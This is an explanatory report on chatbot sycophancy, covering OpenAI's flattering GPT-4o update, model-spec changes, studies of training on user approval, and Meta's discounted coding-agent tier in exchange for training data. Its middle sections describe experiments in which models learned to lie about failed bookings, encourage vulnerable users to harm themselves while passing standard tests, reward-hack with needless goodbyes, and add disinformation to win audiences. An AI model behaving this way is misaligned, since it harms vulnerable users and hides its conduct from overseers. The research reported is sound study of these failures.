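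The available figures don't show whether using ChatGPT harms people's mental health. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, it estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. There is no comparable figure for the months before, or for similar people who don't use chatbots. In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use might have harmed them, or unhappy people might have used ChatGPT more.

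OpenAI accepts, at least in part, the link between the training and the flattery. It is harder to link the flattery to any one person's illness, and lawyers will probably argue that case by case in the courts.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in May 2025 that problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability could now block a release, even if A/B test results were good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more influence and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback.

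The new power to block a release matters most of these changes, because OpenAI had overruled its testers' warning about HH. A sycophancy test won't catch the next fault that users happen to like, so the company still needs people whose judgement can outweigh good metrics. OpenAI has promised to consider what its testers find, but it hasn't given them a veto.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". It said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about clicks or time spent, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign of success. It also began suggesting breaks during long sessions, as Kleinberg and colleagues had proposed for social media feeds.

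In the same statement, OpenAI said it also tracks how often people come back, because it takes return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But HH had a higher daily return rate than its rivals, and OpenAI withdrew it as a mistake. People return to things that flatter them as well as things that are useful, so the return rate needs another measure alongside it. OpenAI said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

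### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had designed to be less agreeable. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

Many users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. In a Reddit discussion that Altman hosted, one user wrote, "I, and many others, have been able to form such strong bonds with 4o," and argued that OpenAI should count those bonds as a success. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

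It would be unfair to dismiss these people as having been fooled. They had used both models and knew which one they preferred, and many had evidently thought about why they valued GPT-4o. A warm manner can matter a lot to someone who is lonely. But someone who depends on a flattering adviser is badly placed to judge the advice, so their preference isn't enough to settle the matter. It would have helped to know how they were doing a year later, which a rating doesn't measure.

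OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Developers could still build it into their own products through OpenAI's API. By then, users could adjust ChatGPT's warmth and use of emoji, and three weeks before the removal OpenAI had made the default personality of its newer GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

That approach lets people have a friendly tone without making it a training target for everyone. It works less well for flattery, because hardly anyone would choose a setting labelled "tell me I'm right". OpenAI was still trying to reduce flattery on 29 October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to use less "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The change applied to people who weren't signed in and those on the free and Go plans, but not to the main GPT-6 model on the more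 expensive Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI didn't explain the difference in its note. The Plus and Pro model may simply have flattered people less to begin with.

### What the companies now tell their models

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on the same day. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new edition tells the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear. One of its five core values is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

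*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two opposite worries OpenAI has about its models. The one closest to the failure of HH is a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The other is that a model might decide for itself what people really want and overrule them. OpenAI asks the model to avoid both. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as their decision.

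In a second example, a user who once asked ChatGPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), it is wrong under the Spec either to place the order without comment or to refuse. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little. This is the conflict between impulse and forethought that Kleinberg and colleagues described, except that this user has said in advance which side the model should take, which most people never do.

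Under the Spec, the model should encourage users' ties with other people where this fits their goals, and should not become a substitute for those relationships. It should also avoid turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. A lonely person who wants nothing more than to talk to ChatGPT every evening is a hard case because these two rules conflict. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

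OpenAI had already made a broader commitment in the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), where it wrote that it would not allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged a year later. OpenAI admits in both editions that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes a character more than it sets rules. Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to be very helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. The constitution also addresses sycophancy. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, told Axios (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026) that Claude can say something that is hard to hear, as long as it isn't harsh, and that doing so is a way of caring for the person.

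Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so it is more than a public promise, though Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to please people. It writes in the constitution that commercial success pays for its research and gives it influence over the industry. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how its reward signals score answers that are true but unwelcome, which would be better evidence than public promises.

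### Growth or data?

OpenAI could not have built HH without the right to train on users' ratings and choices, because those reactions helped to shape it. The case is therefore good evidence that training on product data can make a model serve its users worse. Controlled experiments test this more directly, since HH also included other changes.

Growth explains the decision to release HH better than a wish for more data does. The reported reasons were that users liked HH and came back more often. More visits do produce more records, but ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, and in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model each extra record is worth less to a company that has plenty. HH was likely to raise *R* in the formula from the first section, which would have been a reason to release it even if the company never trained on another conversation.

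Events later that year also point to growth. In October 2025 Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by then, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

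In early December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. He told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example goal. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that he was willing to delay advertising to do this. So Altman wanted the data to make ChatGPT more popular, and he put popularity ahead of immediate income.

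OpenAI appears to have learned something from HH, even though the memo came only seven months later. The Journal reports that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the method, and OpenAI says it adjusted training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. A spokeswoman told Schechner and colleagues that the company balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing. In the worked example, a low weight on ratings does no harm, and a better main reward makes a higher weight safe. But LM Arena was a strange target for a company trying to avoid a repeat, because it ranks models by the same sort of quick choice that had made GPT-4o look good.

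The wish for training data does explain well why ChatGPT so often interrupted people to ask them to choose between two answers. OpenAI also uses these choices to compare versions, but it would need far fewer for that alone. With 10,000 choices, the typical error in the share of users who prefer one version is about half a percentage point. A hundred such comparisons would take a million choices, and ChatGPT was collecting millions every day.

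## Experiments that train chatbots on user approval

The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users combined their ratings with other changes, whereas an experiment can train a model on approval and little else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran such an experiment with simulated users in 2024, the year before the update, and described it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

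### Simulated users who rewarded bad advice

They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users. Each round of the experiment had three steps:

1. The chatbot held short conversations with the simulated users.
2. The users scored its answers, and the researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down.
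3. A training method called KTO made answers like the approved ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely.

The next round used the updated chatbot. KTO suits a company with many ratings because it trains on single answers marked good or bad, while the usual method needs two answers to the same prompt.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
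| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, which a hidden software error blocks | To claim the booking had worked, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on an action | Doubts about trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
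| Political questions | A question that gives away the user's views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The chatbot picked up these habits within a few rounds, although its safety training had discouraged most of them. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, about three times as many as the Llama model.

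In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answer. The researchers concede that this is unrealistic, especially for therapy, since many people with a drug problem would think better of a chatbot that told them a hard truth. They therefore repeated the therapy experiment with progressively smaller shares of users who rewarded harmful answers, down to 2%. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The trained chatbot encouraged the 2% to harm themselves or others and gave everyone else sound advice. The result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the chatbot could evidently use other clues to tell the two groups apart.

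### Why the average looks fine

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a harmful habit, and 20 of them are vulnerable. Of the other 980, 70% approve of honest advice and 10% approve of encouragement to continue. Of the vulnerable 20, 30% approve of honest advice and 90% approve of encouragement. At these invented rates, training on approval would favour honest advice for most users but encouragement for the vulnerable ones, if the chatbot could tell the two groups apart.

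| What the chatbot does | Approvals from the 980 | Approvals from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone honestly | 686 | 6 | 692 |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 686 | 18 | 704 |

A chatbot that can't tell vulnerable users from others gets the most approval by being honest. One that can tell them apart can raise its approval rate from 69.2% to 70.4% by giving the vulnerable users harmful advice. Only 2% of conversations would contain this advice, but every vulnerable user would get it. Someone who read 100 random conversations would usually find one to three harmful ones, which could easily pass for stray mistakes, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

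Standard tests may be even worse at detecting this behaviour, because their prompts may not contain the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran published tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, and it scored no worse than the original model. They learned more by having a similar model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but it often explicitly described manipulating the user to that end.

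### Remedies that backfired

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy setting. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on those tests would have believed it had worked.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A traveller would eventually discover a false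 confirmation, but might never suspect that the chatbot had brought up the weather to hide a software error.

Such a filter removes only what the judge flags as harmful, and users' ratings still decide which of the remaining answers the model learns from. In the therapy setting, the chatbot learned to give plainly harmful advice from borderline conversations that the judge had passed. Removing a conversation also doesn't penalise the model for its answers, which is how Cursor's coding model came to issue broken commands. Williams and colleagues tried to add a penalty by using the rejected conversations as bad examples, but that wasn't reliably better than discarding them.

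### What happened when Meta used real reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction, and they do this for about one answer in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million conversations from these users to predict which answers would get a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward signal to train a chatbot based on Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

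Two other reward signals, for helpfulness and safety, came from the judgements of paid experts. Han and colleagues kept the weights on these at 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions of the chatbot and changed only the weight on predicted hearts. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
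| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. The 9.7% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 19%.

The goodbyes are an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes wished people a wonderful day when they had typed only "ok" or gibberish.

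But saying goodbye more often can't explain most of the extra hearts. The highest weight produced about 20,800 more goodbyes per million answers. If each goodbye raised the chance of a heart by one in 1,000, they would account for about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

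A warmer chatbot may benefit someone who wants company, but the model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals because people rarely reward them. Han and colleagues say the 28% gain maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. The lower weight looks like a more reasonable compromise, since it reduced that score by 4% and produced no obvious run of repeated goodbyes.

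The Meta study supports the mechanism Williams and colleagues described, though in a much milder form. It reports results by type of conversation and doesn't separate vulnerable users from others, so it can't show whether any of them got worse advice than everyone else.

### Models trained to win an audience

A chatbot's messages may also have to win the approval of people other than its user, such as a seller's customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. For each pair of messages, 20 simulated people chose between the two, and the model learned from the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what these people thought of each message. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

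The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. After the second kind of training, its posts won 57.5% of contests against the original model's, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which El and Zou report as an increase of 188.6%. The test used 1,024 news stories, so the number of posts containing disinformation rose from roughly 17 to 49.

Other results fit the pattern less well. Llama's posts also became more popular, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about nine to 15 in 1,024 under the first kind of training, but its sales barely rose. Dishonesty increased in most of the comparisons, but it didn't always bring success, and some of the increases amount to a handful of messages. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the paper's tables those figures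 come from different training methods. The abstract's election figures come from different models.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training on simulated customers can therefore make a model more persuasive to real ones. The comparisons don't show whether the misleading claims caused this preference.

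### How agreeable answers affect people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who got the endorsement felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again.

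In their messages to the other person in the dispute, about 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after agreeable advice. But the study had no neutral chatbot and no group that received no advice, so the critical chatbot's disapproval may have caused part of the difference.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included a group without advice and reached a more favourable conclusion. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much money to give a stranger, or what a taxpayer would owe. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either at once or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

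The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. Compared with no advice, a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap only slightly, but did not widen it.

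In both studies, a more sycophantic chatbot served people worse than a less sycophantic one, but the studies differ in what the chatbot could contribute. A flattering chatbot can still explain how a tax schedule works, but in a quarrel it has heard only one side. Neither result should be treated as typical of all advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning, which fits this explanation. The Reddit discussions that Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* also fit it. Some users tested ChatGPT by proposing a bad business idea, pretending to be someone else or putting the same question to another chatbot. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted the affirmation.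 But people who discuss flattery online have already noticed it. Cheng and colleagues also found that knowing the advice came from an AI did not protect participants from its influence.

A single conversation also can't show what happens with repeated use. The longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,364 Americans among three kinds of chatbot and a group without one. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before. The effect is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, but a rating at the end of a conversation would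 miss this downside.

### How much agreement people want

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one over the neutral and challenging ones. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

Users may not always want more flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be more objective or more sycophantic, and compared them with an ordinary version. They had 200 people discuss policy with the chatbot and another 198 use it for feedback on their emails. In tests where a user insisted on a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Participants found the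 objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one, and their finished emails were of similar quality across versions. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. The researchers also sent the participants' opening messages to 102 other models. On average, every model favoured the side the user leaned towards, but the models had not become more sycophantic since 2024.

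Users therefore seem to reward agreement up to roughly the level that chatbots already show, and little beyond it. This is a reason to doubt that competition for users will keep making the average chatbot more flattering. It also means that a company could lose approval by making its chatbot disagree with users who are wrong. Even if users on average prefer moderate agreement, a minority may reward much more of it, and the model in the 2% experiment learned to exploit such a minority.

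### Keeping the useful part of feedback

Learning from users can improve a product, as it did for Cursor's coding model and for models trained on the replies in real conversations. Han and colleagues cite two earlier chatbots, JUICER and BlenderBot 3x, that used ratings and optional written criticism to correct poor answers. In all of these cases, users explained what was wrong or kept using what the model had written, which provided more information than a judgment of how an answer felt.

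Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that had not trained on hearts, the predicted rate of hearts tracked the change in real hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. Meta could therefore use the prediction to estimate before a release whether users would dislike a new version, and rely on other checks for accuracy and safety. The estimate becomes less reliable once the chatbot trains on it.

Another option is to ask users for ratings later, after they have spent more time with the chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. About 2,000 British adults talked to it every weekday for four weeks, and 1,506 others had one conversation. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out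 of 100, than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was only four points. A company that trained on first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking style almost threefold.

But measuring later isn't enough if the company measures the wrong thing. As people's enjoyment of the relationship-seeking versions faded, they became sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship. Return visits could therefore go up while the experience gets worse. Ratings of helpfulness were more stable, and people never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful overall. But a company can't easily tell which of a month's answers earned a delayed rating, and people who have left don't give one.

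When a company can check the result of a chatbot's work, it can base the reward on that result. In the booking experiment, the chatbot gained by lying because the user couldn't see the error, but the company could have compared the claim with its own booking records. If a claimed booking earned no reward without a matching record, the chatbot would no longer gain by lying. The company would still have to watch for a chatbot that avoids failure by discouraging people from booking.

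Separate rewards for accuracy, safety and approval help only if they apply to the same answers. Han and colleagues used a different set of prompts for each reward, so a needless goodbye could get a high score for predicted hearts without losing points for being unhelpful. They suggest counting hearts only when an answer is helpful enough. If a clarifying question scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, and a goodbye scores 0.2 and 0.9, the goodbye has the higher simple average, 0.55 to 0.50. With a minimum helpfulness score of 0.5, the goodbye earns nothing. This rule depends on a good measure of helpfulness, and a judge who can't see the booking system would give full marks to a false booking confirmation.

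### What the experiments say about current products

The simulations are good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation without anyone intending it, but weak evidence of how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected harmful behavior and instructed the simulated users to reward it. Their models were small even by 2024 standards, and companies combine user ratings with many other signals. A larger model might resist bad incentives because of better safety training, or it might be better at identifying vulnerable users.

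Williams and colleagues cite similar evidence from real people: a 2024 experiment by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions. The model usually knows nothing about paid judges, so they should be harder to exploit individually than users whose earlier conversations a chatbot remembers. None of the experiments described here tested whether a commercial chatbot singles out vulnerable users, though a company could check by giving its model the same request and changing only the description of the user.

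Quick reactions to how an answer feels, including choices between two answers, are the easiest feedback to game. Heart reactions are also rare, so the few people who use them have a lot of influence. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes a deliberate version of this problem, in which a few malicious ratings from ordinary users made a model spread false information.

Corrections are harder to game because the user has to find and describe a fault, but they cover only the faults users notice. The safest signals are results that the user wanted and the company can verify, such as a program that runs or a ticket that exists. The company can also verify a purchase, but a model can get one by misdescribing the product, as some of El and Zou's sales models did.

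## Meta's discount for prompts it may train on

When programmers work with an AI agent, they constantly produce results that a company can check, such as code that passes its tests. Meta began offering a discount in return for such data on 5 August 2026, when it released Muse Code, an agent that writes and runs code from the command line, and a new version of Muse Spark, the model behind it. MacRumors' *Meta's New Mac Coding Agent Costs Up to 20x Less* (2026) gives the prices as $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Customers who let Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers pay $0.10 and $0.20.

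Meta calls the cheaper offer the contributor tier and the other the standard tier. Both run the same model, according to *Models*, a page of Meta's developer documentation. Adi (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing* that contributors can send only 100 requests a minute, while standard customers can send 3,000.

The buyers are mainly developers, who reach the model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Some use it for their own coding, and others build it into apps for the public. Meta had opened this API to American developers only a month earlier (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*). At that time, its terms allowed Meta to train only on content from unpaid use. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that in August Meta replaced "paid" and "unpaid" with "standard"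 and "discounted", which let it train for the first time on content from some paying API customers.

### What one session costs

A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Input tokens are everything the model reads, including instructions, files and error messages. Output tokens are everything it writes, including reasoning the customer never sees. An agent uses far more input than output because the model retains nothing between requests, so the agent has to resend most of the session so far at each step.

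Take a session with 1 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens.

| | Standard | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 input tokens | $1.25 | $0.10 |
| 100,000 output tokens | $0.425 | $0.02 |
| Total | $1.675 | $0.12 |

The contributor saves $1.555, or 93%. Real savings are often smaller in dollars, because Meta charges less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* lists this cached input at $0.15 per million tokens on the standard tier and $0.002 for contributors. If 800,000 of the million input tokens were cached, the session would cost about 80 cents on the standard tier and 4 cents for contributors, reducing the saving to about 75 cents. The calculations below exclude caching.

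### Why the gap is not the value of the data

Tunguz, a venture investor, argues that the difference between the two prices "tells us the value of the data". He estimates that value at $1.24 per million tokens, assuming 30 input tokens for each output token. For a company that uses a billion tokens a day, that is about $454,000 a year. Kilo's *Meta will cut your token bill 20x* makes the same inference and gets $1.15 per million input tokens.

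This is a fair estimate of the data's minimum value only if every contributor would otherwise have paid the full price, and many wouldn't have. The software developer Willison compared the contributor price with that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model that would have run the same session for 32 cents. A student or hobbyist would more likely have used something like Luna than paid Meta $1.675. Meta loses no revenue by giving such a person a discount, though it still pays for the computing.

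Let *P* be the full price of a session, *p* the contributor price, *c* the cost of serving it and *s* the share of contributors who would have paid in full. Without the discount, Meta would earn *s*(*P* − *c*) per contributor on average. With it, Meta earns *p* − *c* from each. The offer pays for itself if the data and any other benefits are worth at least

*s*(*P* − *c*) − (*p* − *c*)

Meta publishes neither *c* nor *s*. Suppose that serving the session costs $0.30 and that one contributor in five would have paid in full. Without the discount, Meta would earn a fifth of $1.375, or 27.5 cents. With it, Meta loses 18 cents on every session. For the discount to break even, the data and everything else Meta gains would have to be worth 45.5 cents per session, which is less than a third of the gap.

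| Share who would have paid in full | What the data and other gains must be worth |
|---|---|
| Everyone | $1.555 |
| Half | $0.87 |
| One in five | $0.46 |
| Nobody | $0.18 |

These figures are minimums, since Meta might value a session at $5 and still offer only $1.555 off.

The data also doesn't have to be worth the whole 46 cents, because Meta wanted customers as well as records. A month before the contributor tier existed, Peers wrote in *Meta Finds a New Way to Spend a Fortune on AI* that Meta apparently meant to subsidise Muse Spark heavily to win market share. *Meta Sparks A Price War* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins", and notes that Meta can cover its own low prices with advertising income. In *If You're Not Paying for the Tokens*, Siegler likewise sees the discount as a way for a company that is behind to win customers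 from the leaders. If winning a contributor brought in 30 cents of later business per session, the data would need to be worth only 16 cents.

The training condition could be useful to Meta even if it never trained on the data. A seller earns more by charging a high price to customers who can afford it and a low one to everyone else, but must keep the first group from taking the low price. Airlines have done this by requiring a Saturday night stay for cheap tickets, which business travellers dislike. Large companies similarly dislike giving up control of their data. dev.ua's *Meta is offering a 95% discount to track usage* quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who points out that these companies pay for tokens on business plans, mainly because of the rules on data retention and corporate control, although consumer subscriptions are 10 to 20 times cheaper. Requiring permission to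 train therefore keeps most of them on the standard tier.

If Meta could not train on customers' prompts, it would still sell access to its models. Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments* says that its earlier API for the Llama models did not train on customers' content. Meta would probably also look for a way to sell cheaply to small developers. Its desire for training data is the natural explanation for the discount's condition, but its desire for growth may explain much of the discount's size.

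### What an agent session records

Suppose a programmer notices that a program loses the last row whenever it exports a spreadsheet, and asks an agent to fix it.

1. The request describes a real fault in the programmer's own words.
2. The agent searches the files, finds a loop that stops one step early and changes it.
3. It runs the project's tests. Two fail, and the error messages go into the next request to the model.
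4. The agent works out that a second report relied on the old loop, and repairs that too. The tests pass.
5. The programmer replies that the fix works but has renamed a function that other programs use.
6. The agent restores the name, and the programmer goes on to another task.

A company that trained only on the finished code would miss most of what is useful in this record, which includes a failed attempt, the evidence that it failed, and the repair. The remark about the function name corrects something that none of the tests would have caught. Kilo describes such a session as "a problem, an attempt, and a verdict". Meta's permission covers only prompts and completions, but the agent keeps resending the history, so the last prompt contains nearly all of these steps.

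The end of the session is harder to interpret, because a programmer who says nothing after step 6 may have kept the fix or thrown it away. Code that passes every test can still be slow, insecure or impossible for the next person to understand, so Kilo's claim that coding data "grades itself" holds for whether a program compiles but not for its overall quality. Cursor's trouble with broken commands showed that even records this detailed need careful grading.

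Companies can also pay experts to produce examples, and Tunguz puts the cost of a verified example at $5 to $50. If only one contributor session in ten were clear enough to learn from, the 46 cents would become $4.60 per usable session, still slightly below that range. This comparison makes the discount look like a slightly better deal for Meta than it is, because a company that hires experts can choose the problem and have someone check the answer.

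Meta also can't choose who accepts the discount. Vercel, which resells access to the model, advises developers on its page *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* to use the tier only for work that is public, synthetic, permissively licensed or approved for sharing. Meta can already download public code, though not the false starts and corrections behind it. If programmers at banks, hospitals and large software firms follow the advice, Meta will see little of the work done there, even though agents meant for offices need examples of work that companies keep private.

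### Recording Meta's own employees

Meta had tried to get such examples from its own staff. In April 2026 it began installing software on US employees' computers to collect data for training agents. The programme, the Model Capability Initiative, recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and menu selections on certain work apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots, according to Fox News. A spokesperson said that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers.

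Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content and used the recordings only for training. Managers couldn't see them, and they played no part in performance reviews. But EMARKETER's *Meta turns employee behavioral data into a competitive AI resource* (2026) reported that employees could not opt out. Some objected at once on the company's internal network. Meta was also planning to cut about 8,000 jobs the following month, so some employees could reasonably have suspected that they were teaching software to do their work.

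Meta paused the programme in June after wide criticism inside the company, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta discounts Muse Spark by about 95%* (2026). It launched the contributor tier about two months later. The discount may not be a replacement, despite the timing, because the recordings would have shown how people move through menus and windows, while a coding session in a terminal mostly contains text. Meta didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about the tier.

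Employees had less choice than contributors and received nothing extra for the recordings. Consent from the person using the computer may also not be enough, because a screenshot of an office computer can contain a colleague's message. That colleague has the same complaint whether Meta pays the user for the screenshot or orders them to provide it.

### What other coding tools do

GitHub and Anthropic train by default on individual users' coding sessions and don't name a price for permission. Siegler says OpenAI gives higher usage limits to people who let it train on their data, which is somewhat closer to Meta's approach. But a higher limit is harder to compare with the loss of privacy than a price per token is.

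By contrast, Zed, which makes a code editor with AI features, doesn't keep ordinary AI requests by default, and its agreements with model providers forbid training on customers' prompts and code, according to Zed's *Feedback and Training Data*. Zed may keep data when a user deliberately shares it or opts in, and an exception for some providers' models allows retention for safety. So a company can sell a coding tool without collecting sessions by default, at least if other companies train the models.

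The best published evidence that sessions improve a model is still the modest gains that Cursor and GitHub reported. Mario Zechner, who develops the open-source coding tool Pi, made a much larger claim. According to dev.ua, he attributed the rapid improvement of coding agents between April and October 2025 to Claude Code, saying that it saved all developers' sessions by default and that Anthropic used them for reinforcement learning.

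That is hard to accept because, until late August 2025, Anthropic asked consumers for permission before training on their sessions. Sessions collected under the new default could therefore have contributed only at the very end of the period Zechner describes. The earlier improvement could have come from opted-in sessions, Anthropic's own staff or tasks written for training.

### How the offer changed after August

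Meta's prices for contributors stayed the same through the autumn. Meta extended the tier to Muse Spark 1.3 in September with no end date, and LLM Reference's *Meta Model API* (2026) still listed output at $0.20 on 10 November. But Meta offered no such discount on Muse Wonder, a stronger model it released in October. *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists only standard prices of $4 and $20.

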